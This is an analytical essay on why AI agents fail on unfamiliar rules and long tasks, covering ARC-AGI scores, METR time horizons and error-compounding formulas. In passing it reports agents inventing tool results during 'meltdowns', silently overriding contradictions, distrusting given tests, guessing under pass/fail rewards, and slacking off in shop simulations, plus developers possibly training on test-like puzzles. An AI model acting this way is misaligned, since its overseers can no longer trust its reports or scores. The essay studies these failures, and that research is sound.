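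Li and colleagues' text games provide a better comparison between agents and humans on new rules. Most agents did better than the average student, although feedback was frequent. A test closer to professional work would have agents and accountants apply the same invented tax code without being told after each return whether they got it right.

### Why rare cases matter more than their frequency suggests

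Suppose 20 of the law firm's 1,000 entries are unusual. An agent that gets 99.9% of the routine entries right and half of the unusual ones is right 98.9% of the time overall. It makes about 11 mistakes, 10 of them in the unusual entries. Standard checks often don't cover these entries, and they may involve more money.

Situations that are individually rare can be common taken together. If each of 200 unusual situations occurs independently in 1% of year-end closes, 87% of closes will include at least one. The training data may contain few examples of each situation, and a benchmark can include only a handful of them. An agent can therefore score well on a test of typical tasks that leaves out most of the situations in which it would go wrong.

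The mistakes may also be the same everywhere. An accountant who misunderstands what to do when a client goes bankrupt harms only her own clients, but a model used by a million firms may make that mistake at every firm where the situation arises.

### Does an agent notice that a case is unfamiliar?

An agent could avoid many of these mistakes by recognising an unfamiliar case and asking someone. To do this well, it has to be calibrated, which means, for example, that about 90% of the answers it is 90% sure of are correct. The experiments above scored answers rather than confidence, so they provide only indirect evidence of calibration.

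They do show that some failures are much easier to notice than others. Sharma and Chopra sorted the errors GPT-5.4 made when it had no tools. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of its attempts failed before the program could start. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 35–60% of the failures were programs that ran normally but printed the wrong result. Sharma and Chopra think the model had seen more Brainfuck and Befunge-98 and so had at least learned to write valid code in them. That is plausible for Brainfuck, but by their count Befunge-98 has fewer public projects than Whitespace. Whatever the cause, an agent that writes valid code for the wrong calculation gets no error message, just as the law firm's books still balance when a fee is in the wrong account.

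Agents also doubt correct work. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* reports that they revised solutions that already passed, distrusted the tests provided, and made up their own inputs instead. This suggests that agents don't reserve extra checking for the cases where they are likely to be wrong.

Pass-or-fail training may encourage agents to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, an agent with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it doesn't know. At work, a wrong answer can be much worse than a question. Suppose a correct entry is worth 1, asking the manager is worth 0, and a mistake costs c. If p is the probability that the agent is right, acting without asking is worthwhile only when

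p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a correct entry does good, the agent should ask unless it is more than 90% sure. But this rule helps only if the agent is less confident about unfamiliar cases. An agent that is 95% sure about every entry, including the contract lawyers' fees, would never ask.

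## Does wider training remove the brittleness or only move it?

The obvious remedy for brittleness is to train on more kinds of task. A model that has practised on enough law firms' accounts will know that contract lawyers' fees can count as an advance. That training might make it better at picking up any unfamiliar rule, or it might only add one more subject the model handles well and leave it just as brittle on the next. The ARC-AGI tests are well suited to distinguishing these outcomes because the AI researcher François Chollet designed them so that preparation would help as little as possible.

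### Puzzles with a new rule each time

The first version of ARC-AGI, from 2019, consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few before-and-after pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that changed them and apply it to another grid. The rule might be to move objects as if gravity pulled them, or to remove everything except the largest shape, as Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains. Every puzzle has its own rule, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, keeps the official test puzzles private.

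ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles need several steps, such as applying one rule after another or working out what a symbol stands for. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the latest version, reports that people take about 300 seconds to do a version 2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for version 1. More than 400 untrained people tried the version 2 puzzles to make sure each was solvable. On ARC Prize's results page, the best score on version 2 rose from 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

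### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar pictures. They also checked whether one short program could solve two different games, which would mean the games were too similar. Only 25 of the games are public, and the private ones are harder and mostly work differently.

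The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took to finish the level, and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who finished it. An agent that takes twice the baseline number of actions scores 25% on the level. ARC Prize stops an agent at about five times the baseline, at which point finishing the level scores 4%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but no game can score more than 100%.

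Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth and add up to 15. Suppose an agent finishes three levels, matching the baseline on the first and taking twice as many actions as the baseline on the other two. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this rule counts only moves in the game, so an agent can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty.

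ARC Prize claims that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so an average person would score less than 100%.

### The rise on version 3

These results use ARC Prize's standard harness. The scores between the first and last come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

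| Model | When | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Squaring can make progress look more sudden than it is. An agent that finishes every level scores 11% if it takes three times the baseline number of actions, and 64% if it takes 1.25 times the baseline. But ARC Prize found that once leading models understand a game, they usually finish it about as efficiently as people do. Most of the rise therefore probably comes from games that the newer models understood and the older ones didn't.

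In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the puzzles in version 2 and 7.8% on the games in version 3. Its skill at the puzzles did not carry over well to the games. Part of the drop may come from the fact that a player also has to explore and remember what happened, whereas a puzzle shows everything at once.

### Practice on similar tasks

ARC Prize believes that developers' training had covered the first two versions of its benchmark too closely, whether or not they intended it. Even without a leak of the test puzzles, a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, few of the secret test puzzles will be very different from anything in the training data.

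The *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites as evidence a line of reasoning from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's prompt gave the model grids of numbers and mentioned neither the test nor any colours, yet the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the colour code for ARC puzzles. The model had clearly seen ARC material. But public ARC puzzles have been online since 2019, and knowing the colour code doesn't show how much the model had practised or how far that practice raised its score.

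Better evidence shows that narrow practice can produce high scores. Cognizant trained a very small model, with 75 million parameters, on ARC material alone, so it can't have had much general ability. After about four hours on a single chip, it solved roughly 76% of the public evaluation puzzles from version 1. The same approach solved only about 17% of version 2, and a team from NVIDIA won ARC Prize's 2025 competition with 24%, using a larger model and computer-generated puzzles. Both version 2 results are far below 92.5%, although a leading developer could afford far more practice puzzles.

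Version 3 is harder to prepare for, but a developer could still build thousands of lookalike games. ARC Prize keeps harnesses made for the test off its official leaderboard, but it can't see what a company trained its model on. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after version 3's format became public, and that the company hasn't explained the model's large gain.

### What the harness keeps

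The standard harness passes the model's written reply on to the next turn but discards its hidden reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a setup that kept this reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. The model scored 38.3%, compared with 7.8% in the standard harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's title, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), describes a smaller gain, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. Chollet accepts such settings because every customer can use them and OpenAI did not develop them for this test.

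GPT-6 Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% came from the same kind of change. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even at the "none" setting, which requests no extra reasoning. That is well above its best score in the standard harness. Oddly, it did better there at "none" (35.2%) than at low effort (17.5%), perhaps because at "none" it reasoned in its written reply, which the harness keeps.

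Forgetting therefore accounted for a good part of the apparent inability to learn the games. But the harness doesn't explain the rise in the table, because all the models listed there used the standard harness.

Agents may also struggle to read the screen, which could make them fail games whose rules they could have learned. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines scores on version 3. ARC Prize rejects this for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It found that the model's score on one game could rise from 0% to 97.1%, through the same interface, when researchers added a hand-made harness. However, one game is weak evidence for all 135.

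### How GPT-6 Astra played

The best evidence for a real improvement in adapting is how efficiently Astra won. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

Astra also kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording where objects were and which moves to make next. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze game. It then added rules for combat and moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. A lookup of memorised games wouldn't produce such notes and programs, although practice on similar games could have taught Astra the habit.

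The comparison with people understates how well they can do. ARC Prize paid its players $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished, which gave them a reason to hurry and no reason to save moves. Astra could think at length before every action. It needed little experience of each game but a great deal of computation. Its 62.7% run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, compared with about $13 a game for a person before bonuses.

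ARC Prize concludes that Astra is meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that it is artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It does not make that claim because the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of the world. Doing the law firm's accounts is more like the games than many jobs are, but a partner can still change his mind about what he wants.

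### Does practice in one setting help in another?

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says developers are mainly betting that a model that practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will acquire general skills, such as making progress for weeks on a vague problem. He calls it "an open empirical question" whether this will work. He takes Dario Amodei's remark about long inputs as a hint that it won't work fully, since training on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei was talking about the length of the input, which is different from the difficulty of the job.

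ARC-AGI scores can't answer the question while developers keep their training data secret. A controlled experiment could. Researchers would take three copies of one model, train the first on office tasks and the second on games, and leave the third alone. They would then test all three on new games and calculate

transfer = (score after office training − score without training) / (score after game training − score without training)

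If the untrained copy scores 20%, the office copy 26% and the game copy 50%, the transfer is 20%, because the office copy gains 6 points and the game copy gains 30. The two trained copies would need the same number of attempts. A copy that practised with arbitrary rewards would also help, because Wang and colleagues' sail problem showed how much of a gain can come from learning the answer format.

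The closest thing to such a test for Opus 5 is Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, though it is less controlled. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so something it had learned elsewhere did carry over. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of a particular kind. It does, but two games aren't enough to establish that explanation, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how the two models' training differed.

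Hand-made strategies carry over just as unevenly. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested the harnesses on the rest. The harness that worked so well for Opus 4.6 on one game left it at 0% on another. Neither game is among the three that the *ARC-AGI-3* paper names as the builders' targets. If the builders hadn't seen either game, the harness worked on one new game and failed on another. The paper draws a stronger conclusion, presenting the result as proof that success on games the builders have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

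Until someone publishes a controlled experiment, the most informative figure is a model's first score on a format that its developer couldn't have prepared for. By that standard, the brittleness has moved, because leading models started with very low scores on version 2 of the ARC test and again on version 3. They have caught up faster each time, taking about five years on version 1, about 16 months on version 2, and less than six months to go from under 1% to 62.7% on version 3. Either better adaptation by the models or faster preparation by developers could explain this acceleration. The first scores on ARC Prize's next test, which is now in development, will be more informative than any further gains on version 3.

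### What developers' spending on data reveals

Many professional tasks may not require general adaptation. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that today's reasoning models can automate any field where the model has enough knowledge of the subject and its answers can be checked exactly. Developers can then automate one field after another, starting with the most profitable. Routine bookkeeping mostly meets both conditions, but designing a bathroom to a client's taste doesn't meet the second.

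The paper overstates the contrast with humans when it adds that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of the field. When Dubey and colleagues removed the familiar cues from a simple video game, people took about 11 times as long to finish it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and now head of Safe Superintelligence, thinks that covering fields in this way hides a basic weakness. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that fixes a bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspects that developers, perhaps unintentionally, design training environments that resemble the tests they want to do well on, which would make test scores rise faster than usefulness.

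Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student does very well after only 100 hours, and Sutskever and Patel agree that this second student will have the better career. The comparison explains why a high score means less after so much practice. But it is circular, because anyone who does that well in 100 hours is by definition a fast learner, and it doesn't rule out that the first student is one too.

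His stronger argument is that evolution may have prepared people to see and walk, but people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning than models do. Mathematics and programming languages may be learnable because people invented them to suit human minds, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

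Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that developers' spending on expert examples is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that if they won't, human-like AI isn't close. He also doubts that the purchases are only a step towards automating AI research, since an automated researcher doesn't need to make good PowerPoint slides. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, when companies paid specialists to write down their knowledge as rules. Millidge says it has moved him slightly towards expecting slower progress.

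But buying the data may just be the cheapest option, since so many customers share the cost. Even an excellent learner would be worth training in advance, just as a law firm prefers to hire an accountant who has already passed her exams. Developers also have products to sell this year, so they would buy the data even if they expected a better learning method in two years. Their spending shows that current models do better with practice on particular tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of how well those models generalise, or how well later ones will.

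Patel accepts this reply for common tools like browsers, but not for skills specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. But the slides look different in each laboratory, and next week she will need some other small skill, so training a model for each one would cost more than it saved. His argument is convincing on this point, and it implies that wider training pushes brittleness towards rarer and more local cases.

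Developers could check whether wide training builds general ability, because they know how much practice data they bought for each new skill and how far the model improved. General ability should let the model learn each new profession from less data than the one before. If the hundredth profession takes as much data as the tenth, the training is only adding to the list of professions the model can handle.

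## Why do small errors spoil long tasks?

An agent may know how to do every step of a job and still get the job wrong. Suppose closing the law firm's books takes 200 steps, such as matching a payment to an invoice or carrying a total to another sheet. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting all 200 right. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 82%.

### When every step has to succeed

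These figures assume that every step has the same chance of success, that one step's result doesn't affect the next, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. If the step accuracy is p, two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and n steps all succeed with probability p^n. Setting p^n equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

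n = ln s / ln p

| Step accuracy | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

At high accuracy, halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the length of task it can complete. If accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, the task length that an agent has a 50% chance of completing rises from 69 steps to 138. A rise from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step. A benchmark that scores single steps would show the same half-point gain in both cases.

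In 2023, LeCun used a similar calculation to argue that models that write one token at a time are "doomed" to go wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it to argue more hopefully that once a model is accurate, ever smaller gains per step are enough to keep doubling the length of the tasks it can complete. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on short benchmarks when it isn't. They then tested whether accuracy per step really stays constant.

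### A test of execution alone

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task that a model could fail only by carrying out the steps badly, so they supplied both the knowledge and the plan in the prompt. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A step counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, so an earlier mistake doesn't automatically make later steps count as errors.

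The first experiment tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been the same at every step, it would have been about 95%, well below what the model achieved on the first step, so its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although adding small numbers requires no extra knowledge.

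The decline could come from the longer input or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Adding errors lowered it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

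Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It probably occurs because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a long list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. The same tendency helps a model learn from correct examples in its input.

Earlier mistakes didn't lower accuracy when models reasoned before each answer. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The training may have made them favor the right answer over the most likely continuation. They also didn't refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning, which is probably part of the explanation, because deleting the earlier turns helped models that don't reason. Prompting a model to check its own answers helped less reliably.

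Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six steps. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the simple formula, Claude's accuracy per step was about 99.95% and GPT-5's about 99.99%. A short test would hardly detect that difference, but it let GPT-5 complete a task about five times as long.

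These models are from 2025, and an agent today would write a program to do the sum. Office work also mixes steps of very different difficulty. The result is still relevant to judgements that an agent can't hand to a program. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including shopping on a simulated website. For the law firm, this suggests that an agent that has misclassified several fees may become more likely to misclassify the next one.

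### METR's time horizons

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps that anyone can count. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures length by the time a skilled person needs. It introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

1. METR collects software tasks that a program can score, and typically has about four engineers attempt each one.
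2. It averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.
3. An agent attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each human task length.

The curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

S(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which this chance is one half. The number b determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may spend less than two hours on a two-hour task, because agents are often faster than people.

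GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 59 minutes in early 2025. By METR's estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian described METR's plot as ending with Mythos in May. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

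Such values are based on few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, but only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more. Errors in the human times add uncertainty. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen, partly because agents read the screen poorly. On the Remote Labor Index, longer freelance projects weren't harder for agents. A 16-hour horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't mean an agent can do two days of accounting.

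### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, connects METR's measure to the simple formula by treating each minute of human work as a step. If the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute, its chance of success halves over a fixed length of task, much as a radioactive substance decays. METR's 50% horizon, h, is then the agent's half-life:

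S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

In this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 50% horizon also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

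Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models' 80% horizons were generally 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close to the prediction, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon. The discrepancy was largest for Claude Opus 4.5. METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the older set of 170 tasks. Ord's model therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27.

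Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k)

Here c sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The rate rises over the task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant-rate model.

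A falling rate still doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Given its 50% horizon, a k of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon at about 44 minutes, and a horizon of 27 minutes would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected the model to have an unusually low k and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents.

Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's. A client who needs 99% reliability therefore can't learn from these data how long a task to give an agent.

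### Why a falling failure rate can be an illusion

Hamilton finds the low values of k reassuring because they suggest that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. But METR's data come from different tasks, and tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Ord had pointed out this problem in a footnote to his first paper.

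Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 10 hours on 70% of tasks and 20 minutes on the other 30%. Across both groups combined, its 50% horizon is 4 hours 51 minutes and its 80% horizon is 26 minutes, which almost exactly match METR's figures for Opus 4.5. On short tasks, most failures come from the hard 30%. On longer tasks, the agent already fails nearly all the hard ones, so its success rate drops only slowly as length increases further. The overall failure rate therefore appears to fall with task length, even though it is constant within each task.

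This example shows only that unequal tasks could have produced the gap. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) generalizes this. Whenever METR's curve puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the curve could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from a mixture of tasks whose failure rates rise as the agent works. The curve alone therefore can't show how the failure rate changes within a task.

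METR's curve could also exaggerate the gap. METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately but reads it off the same fitted curve, where it equals

h × (1/4)^(1/b)

If an agent fails a few short tasks for unusual reasons, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, so its slope, b, and the 80% horizon both fall. For Opus 4.5, b was about 0.58, compared with about 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR expects errors in the human times to lower 80% horizons too, and to raise the most capable models' 50% horizons.

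Part of the difference between models may be noise. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which gives each model its own b, with one that gives every model the same b. The shared b predicted results on new tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared b, every model has the same ratio between its two horizons, so Opus 4.5's unusual ratio may be mostly noise.

They also found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 were almost equally hard for agents. This conflicts with a constant failure rate per minute, if all tasks are equally hard for their length. At a constant rate, an agent that succeeded on 90% of 2-minute tasks would have only a 21% chance on 30-minute ones. The finding also means that progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

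### What repeated attempts reveal

Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an agent that attempted the same task several times either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs were independent and succeeded at the rate the curve predicts, that figure would be about 60%. Many failures are therefore specific to particular tasks rather than random slips that another attempt would avoid.

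Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at one-hour tasks should be as likely as succeeding once at two-hour tasks of the same kind, because both require two hours without a failure. In METR's newer data, two successes at one hour were typically about as likely as one success at 1.6 hours. One success at two hours was therefore less likely than two successes at one hour, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task.

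The evidence for a rising rate is strongest for the five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, it disappears for all ten leading models when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed people doing. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued, but longer tasks may contain harder problems. Zhao's paper is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and drafting, although Zhao reports checking the results personally. The paper's more secure conclusion is that METR's data don't show that agents get more reliable as they go.

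People's success rate falls more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer, possibly because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the human curve combines people of different ability, and Ord notes that this alone would make their failure rate appear to fall as a task goes on. To settle the question, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths.

### Runs that collapse after a good start

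In Vending-Bench, a long simulation that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in February 2025, an agent runs a vending-machine business. It has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, all of which are simple tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some, often after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order. Sometimes the model then went into a long loop of irrelevant activity, and it rarely recovered. The timing of these failures didn't clearly match when the model's input filled up, so running out of space doesn't seem to be the main cause.

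A constant failure rate can explain why a collapse may come at any time, but not why one mistake leads to so many others. In a vending business, a late delivery should cost a few days' sales, but it becomes a disaster if the agent bases its next decisions on a false belief about what is in the machine. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) describes this sequence in controlled tests, where agents generally lost track of their surroundings before they began to take invalid actions. As the researchers gave agents more things to track and made those things depend more on one another, success fell suddenly, at a point that differed between models.

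*Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines a meltdown as a change in which an agent that was wrong but coherent starts looping, contradicting itself and inventing tool results. It detects meltdowns by measuring how varied the agent's recent tool calls are. A harness could use this measure to stop a run, but the agent may already have done damage by then.

Agents can also fail by gradually doing less. In *MerchantBench* (2026), where agents run a simulated online shop, some intervened less and less and stopped following up on earlier decisions. On a measure of whether the operator remained active, people scored 100%, while agents scored between 10.6% and 99.4% in one harness and between 17.8% and 66.1% in another. If an accountant stops chasing missing invoices in October, the December accounts will be incomplete even if every entry is correct.

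### Losing a correct answer

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Coherence Collapse* that coding agents often undo their own progress, whereas in a chain of independent steps, a step done correctly stays correct. The researchers compared 16,758 runs by seven models with human programmers' fixes. When the stronger models failed on SWE-bench Verified in one harness, SWE-Agent, they had already found and edited the right functions in 65% to 69% of cases.

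Kim, Wang and colleagues examined 914 such failures, including some by weaker models, and classed 39.7% as coherence collapse. In most of these, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived in its final answer. In the other 97 collapses, the agent wrote something that overlapped substantially with the correct fix, then overwrote or damaged it. Five of these agents had at some point produced exactly the same fix as the human programmer. The researchers ran the benchmark's tests on those five earlier versions, and all of them passed.

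Saving each version would therefore have rescued those runs, but they make up only about 0.5% of the 914 failures. Even if it rescued all 30 runs that matched the human fix exactly or closely, the share would be 3%. The researchers also identified the right versions by comparing them with the known solution, which an agent doesn't have when it is working. And since models can recall some SWE-bench fixes from training, an exact match doesn't clearly show that the agent solved the problem itself.

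Coherence collapse accounted for 21.7% of these failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 63.7% in the longest quarter. Nearly all of the increase came from repeated edits. Many failed edits make a run longer, so the length may be a result of those edits rather than the cause of the collapse. The share of runs in which the agent damaged a nearly correct fix didn't change with length, so length doesn't fully explain why agents lose good work.

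### Noticing a problem and carrying on

An agent may also see the problem and fail to act on it. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) describes an agent that had to work out which of several variables influence one another. The task stated that nothing influences the variable U, but the agent's analysis produced two arrows pointing to U. The agent noted the contradiction, reversed the arrows without asking what was wrong with the analysis, and failed the task.

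Pandya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for this pattern in 44 runs of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on command-line tasks. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the other 28. Hard tasks produce more contradictions and more failures, so this large difference doesn't show that ignoring a contradiction causes failure.

A much cruder detector, which counts words like "however" and "wait", worked almost as well. When each method flagged 16 runs, 14 of those flagged by the crude detector failed. With a second model, Gemma4-31B, 75% of flagged runs failed, compared with 55% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The first warning typically came after more than four fifths of the run, too late to save much of the work, so Pandya and colleagues suggest using it to stop a run near the end.

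The law firm's agent would show this pattern if it opened the addendum, noted that the addendum conflicted with recording the $23,500 as an expense, and recorded the money as an expense anyway. The agent that Benchek and colleagues tested never opened the addendum, so its record contained no contradiction for a monitor to find.

### How recovery changes the formula

Suppose the agent catches and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they affect anything else. A step then spoils the task only if the agent makes a mistake and also misses it, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). The longest task at success rate s becomes

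n = ln s / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Correcting half its mistakes raises that length to 138 steps, and correcting 90% raises it to 693, the same as improving step accuracy to 99.9% with no recovery. When the error rate is small, correcting a fraction r of mistakes multiplies the length by about 1/(1 − r).

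Mistakes that a check can't detect limit this improvement. If a fifth of the agent's bookkeeping errors leave the books balanced, checking that the books balance can catch at most 80% of its mistakes, so tasks can be at most about five times as long.

Checking can also damage correct work, as it may have done in some of the coding runs. If the agent spoils a share d of the steps it got right, the chance that a step ends up correct is

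p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time (p), and a checker fixes 90% of its mistakes (r) but spoils 1% of its correct steps (d). After checking, 98.9% of steps are right, and the agent has an even chance of finishing a 63-step task without an error. It would have done slightly better with no checking. Because correct steps are so much more common than mistakes, a checker helps only if it almost never spoils a correct step.

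Recovery makes an even bigger difference if the agent can repair mistakes long after making them. Suppose that correct work goes wrong with probability e at each step, and that the agent puts faulty work right with probability c at each step. The chance that the work is correct after many steps then settles at

c / (e + c)

With e at 1% and c at 10%, this is 91%, however long the task. Without recovery, the chance would be 13% after 200 steps and would keep falling towards zero. The accountant recovers in this way when she notices a low profit figure in step forty and traces it back to her mistake in step six.

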